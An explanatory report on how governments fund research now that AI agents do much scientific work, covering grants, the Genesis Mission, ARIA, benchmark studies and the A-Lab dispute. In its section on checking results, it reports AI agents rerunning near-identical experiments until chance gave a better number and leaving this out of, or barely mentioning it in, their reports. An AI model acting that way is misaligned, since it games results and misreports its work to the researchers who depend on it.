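# Public research funding when AI does much of the science

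## How governments fund research, and what AI can now do in it

Public research funding is the money governments spend on scientific research and on developing new technology. In the United States, it flows through agencies such as the National Science Foundation (NSF), which supports research across the sciences, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which supports biomedical research, and the Department of Energy, which oversees a network of national laboratories. These agencies developed when trained people and their ideas were scarce. By late 2026, AI research agents do some of the work of trained people and supply some of the ideas. These systems receive a research goal and tools, such as web search and a programming environment, then plan and carry out many steps on their own. They now produce large numbers of hypotheses, analyses and mathematical proofs at low cost, so governments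 have to reconsider what their research money should buy.

### Why governments pay

Economists classify knowledge as a public good. One person's use of a theorem doesn't leave less of it for others, and once the theorem is published, its discoverer has no practical way to charge people for using it. A firm that pays for a discovery therefore bears the whole cost but gets only part of the benefit, so firms collectively fund less research than would be worthwhile. Vannevar Bush, science adviser to Presidents Roosevelt and Truman, built US policy on this point in his 1945 report *Science: The Endless Frontier*, which led to the creation of the NSF. He argued that some fields of acute public interest were "likely to be cultivated inadequately" with private money alone.

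The argument applies much more to some research than to other research. Patents and secrecy let a company keep most of the return on a drug or a chip design. By contrast, *Science* (Kratsios, 2026), a July 2026 report to the US president from the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, gives the example of a wiring map of the mammalian brain. Many companies could use such a map, but no single biotechnology company could capture enough of the benefit to justify making it. Slow returns also discourage private investment. No investor in the middle of the twentieth century would have paid for particle accelerators.

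Research spending has shifted a long way toward companies since Bush wrote in 1945. Kratsios estimates that the federal government spends about $200 billion a year on research and development, and American companies about $700 billion. Companies have historically spent most of their share on late-stage product development, but their spending on basic research has grown fast over the past two decades and now rivals the federal government's. The public-good argument still implies that private money will leave some research unfunded, though not necessarily the same kinds in 2026 as in 1945.

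### How the money reaches researchers

The standard way to fund research is the investigator grant, which goes to a named scientist for a proposed project. The scientist spends two to four months writing the proposal. A peer review panel of other scientists scores it and advises the agency. According to Kratsios, a scientist who applies to NIH in February is lucky to have an answer by the end of the year. The usual NIH award, the R01, pays about $250,000 a year and suits a small team with a hypothesis it can test in a few years. Universities add a charge for buildings and administration that averages more than 40% at NIH-funded institutions.

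At DARPA, the US military's agency for high-risk technology, a programme manager with a fixed term sets a technical goal, picks the teams and can stop their work. Awards under this ARPA model run to tens of millions of dollars, enough to assemble a new team around an engineering problem. Congress has copied the model for energy (ARPA-E) and health (ARPA-H), and these two agencies together account for billions of dollars.

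Some research equipment, such as a billion-dollar particle collider, costs more than any university or firm will spend on it. Governments build these machines at national laboratories and run many of them as user facilities, which are large shared instruments open to outside researchers. A typical example is the synchrotron, a ring-shaped accelerator whose X-rays reveal the structure of proteins and materials. The public pays for the machine and its staff, and visiting scientists compete for time on it.

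With a prize, the government names a result and pays whoever delivers it, so the entrants carry the cost of failure and nobody has to judge a proposal. The NSF recently launched a hybrid called X-Labs, which pays full-time independent teams outside universities as they reach agreed milestones. Kratsios sees a need for such teams on mid-sized projects, which take tens of millions of dollars, ten to a hundred people and about five years.

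Most of these channels fund all the parts of a research project together. An R01 grant covers the thinking, experiments, statistics and writing, because one small group did all of them and its time was the main cost. Funders seldom had to ask what each part was worth separately. AI agents have made some parts very cheap but barely changed the cost of others, and funding them together makes this difference hard to see.

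### From the question to the hypothesis

Surveys of AI research agents usually divide research into stages. *A Survey of AI Scientists* (Tie, Zhou and Sun, 2025) uses six, from literature review to finished manuscript. A funder needs a list that continues past the manuscript, because a manuscript is not yet a result that anyone can rely on. Somebody has to choose a question, form a hypothesis, design and run a test, analyse the outcome, check it, and then understand it well enough to use it.

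Agents appear to be weakest at choosing questions, though hardly anyone has measured this. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), a coding agent given written instructions chose its own questions and produced five complete papers with no research input from people. AI reviewers rated the papers favourable or borderline for a workshop but below the standard of a main conference, and gave them low marks for novelty and generality. Nobody calibrated those reviewers against human decisions, so the marks are a rough guide at best. Physicists have a similar impression, based on experience and conversation. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents asked for new problems dwell on details a human might find uninteresting, and that they are poor at dropping a problem that proves too hard and finding an easier one of equal interest.

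AI has a much better record on hypotheses, and the best-known cases come from laboratory biology. Google built Co-Scientist on its Gemini language model. A scientist gives it a research goal in plain language, and several agents share the work. One generates hypotheses, another criticises them with the help of web search, another pits them against each other in debates and ranks them by the results, and another reworks the strongest. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes tests of the system on three biomedical problems, with experts steering it in each.

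One of the problems was how certain pieces of DNA that help spread antibiotic resistance get from one bacterial species into another. José Penadés and colleagues at Imperial College London had spent most of a decade studying it. They had found that the DNA picks up tails from a range of viruses that infect bacteria, and that the tails let it into new hosts. The finding was still unpublished when Penadés put the question to Co-Scientist in 2024. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) reports that the system returned five explanations within two days and ranked the team's own answer first.

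Google DeepMind adds that the hint would have saved the team years. That may be right, but the team spent the decade proving the hypothesis as well as thinking of it, and Co-Scientist only proposed it. Penadés could recognise the correct answer immediately because the laboratory had already done the experiments. Without them, the researchers would have had five plausible explanations still to test.

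The liver study shows the division of labour more clearly, because nobody knew the answer beforehand. Gary Peltz of Stanford University was looking for existing drugs that might treat liver fibrosis, the scarring that leads to cirrhosis. Peltz chose two candidates based on the literature and his long experience, and Co-Scientist chose three. The laboratory then tested the drugs on live human liver cells. Neither of Peltz's choices helped, but two of Co-Scientist's blocked the scarring and promoted the regrowth of liver cells. Five drugs are a very small sample, and Google DeepMind itself presents the case as a favourable example. In the third application, Gottweis and colleagues found that several drugs and drug combinations Co-Scientist had proposed for acute myeloid leukaemia killed leukaemia cells in laboratory cultures at doses a patient could plausibly receive. All of this evidence comes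 from cells and tissue cultures, so clinical trials are needed to find out whether any of the drugs works in patients.

Outside researchers have begun to treat the output of such systems the same way. In *When AI Does Science* (2025), researchers treated each discovery that another system, KOSMOS, had reported in radiation biology as a preliminary hypothesis and compared it with simple null models, which show what chance alone would produce. They found examples of both promise and pitfalls. They ran these tests because a language model writes equally convincing prose around good and bad hypotheses.

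### Mathematics and theoretical physics

Agents have gone furthest in research that needs no laboratory. In September 2026 OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, showing that the equations for the flow of a fluid can break down in finite time from a smooth start. The Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million for an answer since 2000. Agents also proved a long-standing conjecture about percolation, the study of how random networks become connected. They showed that no infinite cluster exists at the exact threshold of connection, in any dimension from two upwards. Earlier in the year an AI system had disproved Paul Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Chandra and colleagues, who list these results, note that in some cases the person prompting the agent had no formal mathematical training. The Navier–Stokes and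 percolation results also have formal proofs that a computer can check line by line.

The pace of AI progress matters for anyone planning a five-year grant. In February 2026 mathematicians set ten unpublished research problems in a challenge called First Proof, and the best entrant, Google DeepMind's Aletheia, solved six in the week allowed. The Navier–Stokes solution came seven months later.

In physics, the evidence comes from a test of everyday calculation, for which Chandra and colleagues collected 50 unpublished problems from specialists in areas from fluid flow to quantum gravity. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less, and an expert from a neighbouring field considerably longer. Each had a numerical answer that nobody could guess. One problem was to calculate, for a black hole in four dimensions, a quantity that an earlier paper had worked out in five. This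 meant finding the paper, adapting its equations and solving them numerically, with care at the singular points.

GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, solved 49 of the 50 problems at an average cost of less than $3 each. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 34, and two models with freely downloadable weights, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM 5.3, solved 27 and 21. Astra still solved 46 without web access, so it had evidently memorised much of the literature. Each agent attempted the set only once, so every score is uncertain by a few points. The organisers at first marked several more of Astra's answers wrong, but when they checked with the experts who had set those problems, they found that the error was in the human solution in every case.

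These problems are what physicists call "turn-the-crank" work, which applies known techniques to a new case. Agents had produced no notable breakthrough in theoretical physics by October 2026. Chandra and colleagues suggest this is because a calculation with a checkable answer comes late in research, after someone has built a theory, asked a good question of it and made that question computable. The mathematical results fit this explanation, since people had posed the Navier–Stokes and unit distance problems long before any agent attempted them.

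### Experiments that run on a computer

AI research is the best place to observe agents designing and running experiments, because the whole experiment is software. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) isolated the design step using eight machine-learning problems, such as choosing data for training a language model. The model under test proposed each experiment and interpreted the result, while a separate coding agent, the same for everyone, did the programming. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same rules, without AI help in designing experiments, and the best expert attempt on each problem served as the standard.

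The measure divides the computing time the expert needed to reach a given score by the time the model needed, so a ratio of 2 means the model needed half as much time. Claude Opus 5.5's ratio was 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An average run cost $282, against $9,123 for a human expert. The best models' ratio has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of the final result has doubled more slowly, about every fifteen months.

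However, TasteVal gave its entrants a fixed problem and a quick, reliable score after each attempt. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring rule on four of the problems, the ratios of the two models they tried fell by roughly half, though four problems are too few to be sure of the size of the drop. They also had 540 of the models' submissions classified by originality, and none contained a component new to the literature. None of the human submissions did either, so problems of this size may not require invention.

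Two other studies required original ideas, and the agents failed in both. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time each and asked for a new technique for the later stages of training a language model. The study compared their methods with one from a recent human paper that neither model had seen. After an adjustment for its slower training, Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, apparently by copying older work. Fable 5's method achieved none. GPT-6 Astra, a later model that seems to have memorised the human paper, scored highest but still fell short of the human method, so having the idea was evidently only part of the difficulty. The study used only one human paper for comparison, and others might have been easier to match.

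Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, set a task closer to a real research project. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. For each question, they gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 six days, $3,000 of model use and additional credit for experiments. The agent did all the engineering, including repairing broken computing environments and running hundreds of experiments, and produced a complete manuscript for each question. The original researchers then reviewed the manuscripts as they would conference papers and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

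The logs show where the projects went wrong. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents discarded their most ambitious ideas after small, weak tests and spent the remaining days on the rest. They finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and had their own answers to the same questions, which may have made them harsher. A rerun of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in nearly all the same ways.

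The use of a newer model, Opus 5.5 rather than Opus 4.8, explains only a little of the difference between these studies. Jaffe and Sherburn also tested Opus 4.8 on problems with a fixed goal and a score, and it achieved a ratio of 0.84, not far below the best human experts. When the same model had to decide for itself what would count as an answer, it wrote papers that experts rejected outright. Even with performance figures to aim at, Owen and Bye's agents did not invent a useful method. Agents in 2026 are very good at adapting known techniques to a stated target, but the evidence that they can choose the target or invent a technique is much weaker, at least outside mathematics.

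### Checking, understanding and use

Agents sometimes help with checking, but they also create more work to check. Astra exposed errors in the physicists' solutions. Yet both agents in Owen and Bye's study repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better number, and the agents' reports mentioned this only in passing or left it out. Researchers had to go through every result by hand. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, the agents' own reviewing tool never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts later raised. The agents added caveats to the text and carried on in the same direction.

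Outsiders often lack the material to check the results of automated research systems. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 of these systems, mostly in computing. Most of the developers (83%) had released their code, but only 38% had released the random seeds or execution records that another group would need to reproduce a run. The same share reported any method for checking whether a result was new.

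There is little direct evidence on understanding and use. Thang Luong, who led the Aletheia project, expects "proof indigestion" in mathematics, as agents find results faster than people can absorb them. The closest thing to a measurement comes from *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), which tested leading models on tasks that staff at Epoch AI, a group that studies AI progress, do regularly, from graphic design to planning research projects. Hong, Burnham and Bye graded the output by the standard they apply to colleagues. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each scored 65% on average, so their work is useful if a colleague can complete it but is a problem if no one supervises it.

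### The next dollar

The cost of research now varies greatly from one step to another. An AI agent can do a day's worth of a physicist's calculations for about $3. A test on living cells takes as long as the cells take to grow, whether a person or an AI proposed it, and the laboratory costs money throughout.

A public agency with a fixed budget can spend more on one step of research only by spending less on another. It therefore has to compare how much more reliable and usable knowledge an extra dollar would produce at each step, after subtracting whatever companies or charities would have paid for anyway. A result that people can use needs every step, but an indispensable step can still be a bad place for the extra dollar. For example, a laboratory that can test five drugs against liver fibrosis gains almost nothing from its thousandth candidate, but it might gain a good deal from the means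 to test a sixth drug.

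## The case for paying for AI-driven discovery directly

Supporters of AI-driven discovery would spend additional research money on applying AI to important scientific problems as fast as possible. The money would cover AI agents, the computers that run them, models trained on scientific data, and connections to the instruments that test what the agents propose, so that all the steps of a project speed up together, not just the generation of hypotheses. The US government adopted this policy in November 2025 with the Genesis Mission, a programme led by the Department of Energy.

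### The value of speed

The first argument is that earlier discoveries do more good. If a drug would prevent 10,000 deaths a year, using AI to make it available three years earlier would save 30,000 lives, even if human researchers would eventually have found it. Better batteries and working fusion plants would also be worth more the sooner they arrived. Kratsios estimates that a new material takes around 20 years to go from discovery to use, and thinks that automated experiments could cut this by a factor of ten. This projection can only come true if research takes up most of the 20 years, rather than building factories, finding customers and getting regulatory approval.

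Governments also want to make discoveries before their rivals do. In the executive order *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), President Trump described a "race for global technology dominance" and compared the effort needed to the Manhattan Project. This argument fits awkwardly with the public-good case for funding research, because a published theorem is as useful in Beijing as in Chicago. A country gains an edge only from results that it keeps to itself or puts to use first, which is realistic for a chip design or a reactor but much less so for basic science. The order reflects this tension by calling for collaboration with universities and companies as well as strict vetting of outside users and compliance with export controls. Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026) reports that the programme also has a $1 billion information-sharing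 partnership with Japan.

### Access to agents and computing

A third argument is that some scientists can't get the best tools. Companies produced nearly 90% of notable AI models in 2024, and the research group Epoch AI identified none from academia, according to *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026). In a survey of academic AI researchers from the same year, a typical respondent could use about four graphics processors at a time, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing.

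How much this matters depends on the work. Almost any department can afford to have an agent do physics calculations, but fewer can afford experiments on AI models. Each agent in Owen and Bye's test had enough processor time to run four processors nonstop for a month.

*Innovation Under Resource Constraints* (Boudou and McKeon, 2024) provides the best evidence on what scientists do with extra public computing. It covers 711 projects on XSEDE, an NSF-funded network of US supercomputers. A committee first judged how much computing time each project would need if there were no shortage. Because these recommendations always exceeded the time available, administrators used a formula each quarter to cut them to fit. Two projects with the same judged need could therefore receive different amounts, depending on demand at the time. Most studies of research funding lack such a comparison, because promising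 projects usually get more money and also produce more results.

A 10% larger allocation of computing time led to about 15% more papers. The effect may be this large because researchers often can't split a big simulation between machines, so a modest cut may rule out a whole study. With more computing time, scientists also chose newer and less popular topics, tried subjects they had never studied, and combined a wider range of topics in one project. Their papers received fewer citations but appeared in journals of the same quality, so Boudou and McKeon suspected that unfamiliar topics, not poor work, were the reason.

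This is good evidence that a shortage of computing makes scientists cautious, but it comes from a working paper on conventional supercomputing, and nobody knows how many of the extra papers contained a valuable discovery. Broader comparisons are harder to interpret. *AI and Supercomputing are Powering the Next Wave of Breakthrough Science* (2025) reports that, across more than five million publications, papers combining AI with supercomputing were up to three times as likely as conventional papers to introduce new concepts. However, strong research groups tend to have better computers and might have produced novel work without them. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) reaches the conclusion in its title for papers at leading conferences on language processing.

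Public computing doesn't automatically reach the people who lack it. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* reports that researchers at the most research-intensive US universities used roughly three-quarters of the computing time on national systems from 2014 to 2023. The NSF now leads the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which is intended for scientists anywhere in the country. According to NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years*, 13 federal agencies and 28 private contributors support it with computing, data, tools and training.

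The form of support may matter as much as the amount. *Open Science, Closed Models* (2026) compares papers whose authors had credits from a computing company with papers whose authors had time on public machines. Credits were associated with less use of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, while direct allocations of computing time were associated with more. Credits were associated with no detectable difference in whether papers engaged with AI at all. A scientist with time on a public supercomputer can run any model on it, whereas credits work only on one vendor's platform. These findings are correlations, but they give funders a reason to be careful with donated credits.

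### The Genesis Mission

The Department of Energy was a natural choice to run a programme that joins AI to scientific equipment, because it already owns much of that equipment. Its 17 national laboratories employ about 40,000 scientists, engineers and technical staff and receive around $20 billion a year. They operate supercomputers, particle accelerators and synchrotrons, and hold data from decades of experiments.

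The order directed the Secretary of Energy to build the American Science and Security Platform, which is to combine these resources with AI agents, models trained for particular sciences, and robotic laboratories. A materials scientist, for example, might train a model on records of past alloys and have an agent use it to search for a stronger one. A supercomputer would simulate the most promising candidates, a robotic laboratory would make and measure the best of those, and the measurements would improve the model for the next round. At present, a scientist who wants to work this way has to arrange access to each part separately and make the parts exchange data.

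The secretary had 60 days to propose at least 20 national challenges for the platform, and 270 days to try to demonstrate it on one of them. The department published 26 challenges in February 2026, ranging from designing materials and discovering quantum algorithms to improving particle accelerators and expanding the electricity grid, according to the American Nuclear Society's *DOE publishes 26 Genesis Mission AI challenges for energy and national security* (2026). FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* (2026) reports that the platform debuted publicly in July, on day 240, in a pre-recorded video that slightly disappointed some of the audience. The video showed how users from any partner institution can sign in once, choose an AI model and start work without going through procurement. Gina Tourassi of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which helped to build the platform,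 described the single sign-on as both an administrative and a technical challenge.

The first large sum was $320 million in December 2025, most of it for projects at national laboratories (Zhang, 2025, *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape*). A competition for research teams followed in March 2026. Darío Gil, the under secretary who directs the mission, told Axios that the competition had drawn more than 5,000 proposals, about two and a half times as many as the department's next largest call. By October the department's first-year total was 297 projects, equal to less than 6% of the number of proposals. Most are small first-phase projects. The largest, in nuclear energy, will receive $60 million over three years.

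Private partners also contribute. In December 2025 the department signed agreements with 24 organisations, including leading AI companies, chip manufacturers and cloud providers. By the following July the mission's consortium included 41 companies, non-profits and philanthropic organisations, and the Department of Energy (2026) put the partners' commitments at more than $800 million. That total combines direct funding with computing credits, access to models and staff expertise, so it is hard to compare with a government grant. The credits may also make scientists dependent on the companies that donate them.

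In July 2026 the White House pledged a much larger sum, $5 billion, for AI in science. *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reports that the money will come from the NSF, NASA and other agencies, and that total federal research funding is set to fall in 2027. At the hearing where Kratsios described the plan, members of Congress asked about nearly $1 billion in delayed NSF grants. According to *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026), Gil has since disputed reports that his office is diverting research funds to Genesis, and he wants Congress to appropriate more money for research overall.

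How good the programme has to be depends on where the money comes from. If Congress adds $5 billion to the research budget, AI-driven discovery has to be worth $5 billion to taxpayers. If the money comes out of existing research budgets, it also has to achieve more than the research it displaces. The arguments about cures and competition don't show that it would, because the displaced research might have led to cures too.

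The first year produced awards, partnerships and a platform, but most of the promised scientific results are still to come. In October Gil said that the teams behind 12 new awards, worth $159 million, had "already demonstrated what is possible". But the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) describes what the teams will build. One team, led by the University of California San Diego, will enlarge a database of RNA structures fivefold. Another will use AI to speed up supercomputer calculations in particle physics. Many of the first-phase teams had won their awards only in July, so we can infer very little about the programme from the absence of discoveries by December.

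### Choosing problems that suit AI

Kratsios says such a programme should start with the problems best suited to today's AI systems, which are those with a very large number of possible answers, plenty of structured data, and a clear measure of progress. Protein structure prediction had all three. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the chain could take far too many shapes to try one by one. Decades of X-ray crystallography had supplied known structures for a model to learn from. A regular contest called CASP, in which teams predict structures before the answers are public, showed which methods worked.

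The rule suits AI agents, which do best with a fixed target and a score, but it fits some of the mission's challenges better than others. Materials design fits well, since chemists can combine elements in countless ways, public databases describe many known crystals, and laboratories can measure the desired properties. Quantum algorithms offer a huge search space but comparatively few past successes to learn from. Expanding the grid fits less well, because much of the difficulty probably lies in permits, construction and finance, and better predictions would remove only part of it.

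A funder that followed the rule strictly would also neglect important problems that lack good data. For example, a rare disease with a few hundred scattered patient records would not qualify, however many lives a treatment would save.

### What "doubled productivity" could mean

The mission aims to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade, a goal stated in the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025) but not in the order itself. Doubling in ten years means growth of about 7% a year. But productivity is output divided by input, and science has no agreed unit of output.

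Counting papers would make the goal almost meaningless now that AI agents can write them, and counting citations is little better. Kratsios warns that both counts become targets for people to game. They can also give opposite results for the same spending. On XSEDE, extra computing time produced more papers but fewer citations.

A more useful method would be to choose a set of tasks in advance and track the time and money needed to complete them. For example, the department could record what it costs to find a magnet that reaches a certain strength without rare-earth elements, then do the same for a comparable task every two years. This method would miss unexpected discoveries, since it works only for goals that can be stated in advance. The department also revises its list of challenges every year, and would have to keep reporting on the ones it dropped. Otherwise the average would improve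 simply because it had removed the hard problems.

Even a good measure wouldn't show how much the mission had contributed, because scientists everywhere are adopting AI. American science might become twice as productive without Genesis, or fail to do so despite it. To estimate the mission's effect, the department needs a comparison group, which it could draw from the thousands of teams its competition turned down. It could track the teams that narrowly missed an award and compare them with those that narrowly won. It could also ration time on the platform by formula, as XSEDE did, and study the results. The order requires an annual report on measurable scientific advances, publications, prototypes and partnerships, but it doesn't require a comparison of this kind.

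### A smaller bet in Britain

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds ambitious, high-risk research, has started much smaller. It spends around £10 million a year on AI in science, according to ARIA's *AI in Science*, less than the largest Genesis project will receive in an average year. The Department of Energy chose national problems and then looked for ways to apply AI to them, whereas ARIA's AI Scientists programme focuses on the AI itself, specifically systems that carry out the entire research process without continuous human intervention.

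ARIA argues that without new infrastructure and new ways of organising research, access to AI models will bring only small improvements to existing methods. It plans to expand what works and change the rest. This approach is sensible while the abilities of agents change every few months, and a failed project costs little. But £10 million can't buy a supercomputer or a national collection of scientific data. If the main gains come from joining such resources together, a small programme won't achieve them.

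### What industry would do anyway

Critics of direct public spending on AI can point out that American firms committed more than $400 billion to AI infrastructure in 2025, 80 times the White House pledge. If a company would have built a scientific model anyway, a public grant for it only moves the cost from shareholders to taxpayers. Even the standard example of AI-driven discovery, the 2020 breakthrough in protein structure prediction, came from a private firm, Google DeepMind.

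The administration's answer to this is in a July 2026 memo on research priorities for the 2028 budget. In it, Kratsios and Russell Vought, the White House budget director, present Genesis as a way to bring AI to all the sciences without crowding areas of AI research that have abundant private capital. They tell agencies to favour work that industry is unlikely to pursue, such as science-specific models that need more data and computing than any one organisation can assemble, and basic tools that competing companies could all use. They also say that public computing centres should offer things the market doesn't, such as secure facilities for sensitive research, and that agencies should consider buying ordinary computing from commercial providers. An agency that wants to significantly expand later-stage development has to explain why the work wouldn't happen without federal money.

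This is the right test, but to apply it an agency has to estimate what companies would have done without the grant, and companies that want the grant have little reason to be frank about that. Some of the October awards pass easily, because no company is likely to pay for calculations about the basic building blocks of matter. The case is less clear for a project led by Commonwealth Fusion Systems, a private company, to build a detailed computer model of its own fusion demonstration device, SPARC. The company has an obvious commercial reason to want the model. Public money could still be worthwhile if it speeds up the work or makes the results available to other fusion researchers, but the department would have to show that it does. The memo came out one day before the first team awards, too late to have guided their selection.

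Combining the memo's instruction with the rule for choosing problems raises a deeper difficulty. A scientific problem with good data and a clear score attracts AI companies for the same reasons it attracts governments, and if the answer has commercial value, a company may well find it first. The problems left over are often ones that AI can't yet tackle because nobody has collected the data. Protein structure prediction was once such a problem. Google DeepMind's model learned from structures that scientists, many of them on public grants, had spent decades measuring.

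## The case for paying for experiments, instruments and data

Others would spend additional public money on measurements like those protein structures, and on the instruments and archives needed to make and keep them. They expect AI companies to supply plenty of hypotheses without a subsidy. *Science Infrastructure in the Age of AI*, a July 2026 essay by a writer who works in philanthropy, makes this case most directly.

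### Scarce tests and shared instruments

The essay argues that because AI-generated hypotheses cost so much less than laboratory tests, the limit on progress moves from having ideas to checking them. Materials science has already reached this point. According to *A Synthesizability-Guided Pipeline for Materials Discovery* (2025), scientists have proposed more than ten times as many inorganic crystals as anyone has made. Checking a recipe for a new material takes a laboratory and often weeks of work, as Pires, Cavignac and colleagues (2026) point out in *Materials research with a general-purpose agent*.

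Someone then has to pay for testing capacity. A high-end electron microscope costs tens of millions of dollars, and a synchrotron can cost billions. Once a machine is running, another user adds little to the cost, but no single university or company has enough work to keep it busy. Economists call such a shared resource a club good. Like a swimming pool, it can serve many members at once until it gets crowded, and the owner can keep non-members out. The essay concludes that markets will build too few of these machines, so public agencies and philanthropists have to build them.

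Some laboratories can survive without subsidies by charging users, as swimming clubs do, so the label alone doesn't prove that conclusion. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* reports that Ginkgo Bioworks, a US automation company, quotes prices for experiments that customers submit online, then runs them remotely. Fees work less well for basic research, because its published results bring in no income to pay them. AI may weaken the argument for subsidies in places, because a company has more reason to buy its own instrument if agents produce enough hypotheses to fill the instrument's schedule. The case for public funding is therefore stronger for billion-dollar machines and basic science than for moderately priced equipment that drug companies will want anyway.

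The essay also presents an instrument as a safer purchase than a research project. A grant to test one theory of Alzheimer's disease may achieve little if the theory is wrong, while researchers can use a microscope to test hundreds of theories. But the agency still has to bet on a field and a type of measurement. Astronomers and particle physicists make that bet in field-wide planning exercises, where they agree on the telescopes and accelerators they need most. Chemists and biologists, whose instruments are smaller and more varied, would probably find it harder to agree.

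Evidence for the overall claim is thin. The essay acknowledges that few people outside the history and sociology of science have studied what instruments contribute, partly because metascience, the empirical study of how research works, relies heavily on counts of papers and patents. It points to China, which is building more than 90 very large facilities and more than tripled its spending on scientific equipment and other capital between 2015 and 2024. But higher spending isn't evidence that the facilities speed up discovery. The only measurement the essay cites is Boudou and McKeon's finding that extra supercomputer time led scientists to newer topics, which is about computing, not laboratories.

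Google DeepMind reached a similar conclusion in the same month. Many scientists already struggle to get enough time in experimental facilities, and the company expects AI-generated ideas to lengthen the queue. It wants public research bodies to invest in their existing laboratories and rent bench space or instrument time to researchers testing computational predictions. The company has set up its own laboratory inside the Francis Crick Institute, a British centre for biomedical research, and pays some independent scientists to test hypotheses its agents helped produce. It has a commercial interest in the advice, because more public testing capacity would make its agents more valuable. An agency could follow the advice and still charge companies the full cost of the time they use.

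### How an autonomous laboratory works

One way to get more tests is to build autonomous laboratories, in which software chooses, runs and interprets experiments with little human help. The best-known example is A-Lab, which the University of California, Berkeley, and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory run together. It makes inorganic materials by mixing and baking powders. Popular Science's *Tony Stark would love this new experimental materials lab* put its cost at $2 million. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes how it works.

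A run starts with a list of target compounds that calculations predict to be stable or nearly stable. For each target, a model trained on published recipes looks for similar known materials and suggests up to five sets of starting powders, and another model suggests a temperature. A machine then weighs and mixes the powders, and robot arms carry them to a furnace. Once the product cools, the robots grind it and place it in an X-ray machine. Crystals scatter X-rays in patterns that depend on how their atoms are arranged, so software can compare the pattern with those of known and predicted compounds and estimate how much of the sample is the target.

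If the target makes up no more than half of the sample, the laboratory tries again. Its planning software records which powders reacted and what intermediate compounds they formed. It combines these observations with calculated reaction energies to choose powders that avoid intermediates with little energy left to drive the final reaction. One calcium iron phosphate, for example, gave a poor yield because the powders first formed two such intermediates. The software found a route through a different compound, and the yield rose by about 70%. The software can also skip recipes that would only lead to a mixture it has already recorded, which can remove up to 80% of the possible experiments.

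A-Lab tried 355 recipes in 17 days, and Szymanski and colleagues reported that it had made 41 of its 58 targets. Recipes based on the literature produced 35 of these. The learning loop improved the yield of nine targets, including six that the original recipes had failed to produce.

### The dispute over A-Lab's materials

Other chemists soon questioned whether any of the 41 materials was new. Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026) explain in *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* that the calculations assume an ordered crystal, in which each element has its own positions. In the compound that forms, two elements may mix over the same positions, and this disordered material may already be known. Leeman and colleagues re-examined A-Lab's X-ray data and concluded that the lab had discovered no new materials. About two-thirds of the compounds were more likely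 known, disordered materials, and earlier papers had reported most of the others.

In a correction since published in *Nature*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (*Author Correction*) say that they had meant new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". They removed one compound that was in the training data by mistake, re-analysed the X-ray patterns of the other 40 by hand, and found four of them inconclusive. They now count 36 successes among the 57 targets and have dropped "novel" from the title. That count still includes partly disordered versions of the targets, which the critics would not accept. The run remains good evidence that robots can work through a list of recipes and make something close to most of the targets, though it does little to show that they can discover materials.

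Di Gianluca and colleagues tried to make 34 predicted compounds themselves, and most did not form as predicted, so the robots were not the main problem. Only three were previously unreported compounds with an ordered structure that a database had predicted to be stable. The researchers later searched the literature more thoroughly and found that three other targets had already been reported.

These results weaken the argument from the backlog of untested crystals, because many of the candidates are evidently not worth trying to make. Better selection can save a lot of laboratory time. Gautier and colleagues, whose work Di Gianluca and colleagues describe, stayed within one family of compounds that chemists understand well, and 15 of their 16 targets formed as predicted. Andrew Beam of Lila Sciences, which builds AI for scientific reasoning, made a broader version of this point when he told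 Scientific American that most discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize are "not throughput-limited; they are intelligence-limited". Lila has an obvious interest in that view, but a funder should still compare the price of another furnace with the price of selecting candidates better.

By 2026 A-Lab was working at roughly 100 times the speed of a human researcher, according to Scientific American. It still stops when a rack jams or a sample spills, and alerts a graduate student, who may be asleep. The Berkeley group has also built a version inside a sealed, nitrogen-filled box for materials that react with air. In *Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory*, Fei, Rendy and colleagues (2026) used it to look for battery materials, with AI agents choosing what to make. Only one of the first 75 samples the agents proposed met the targets for purity and conductivity, compared with four of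 the last 75, but with so few successes the improvement could easily be luck.

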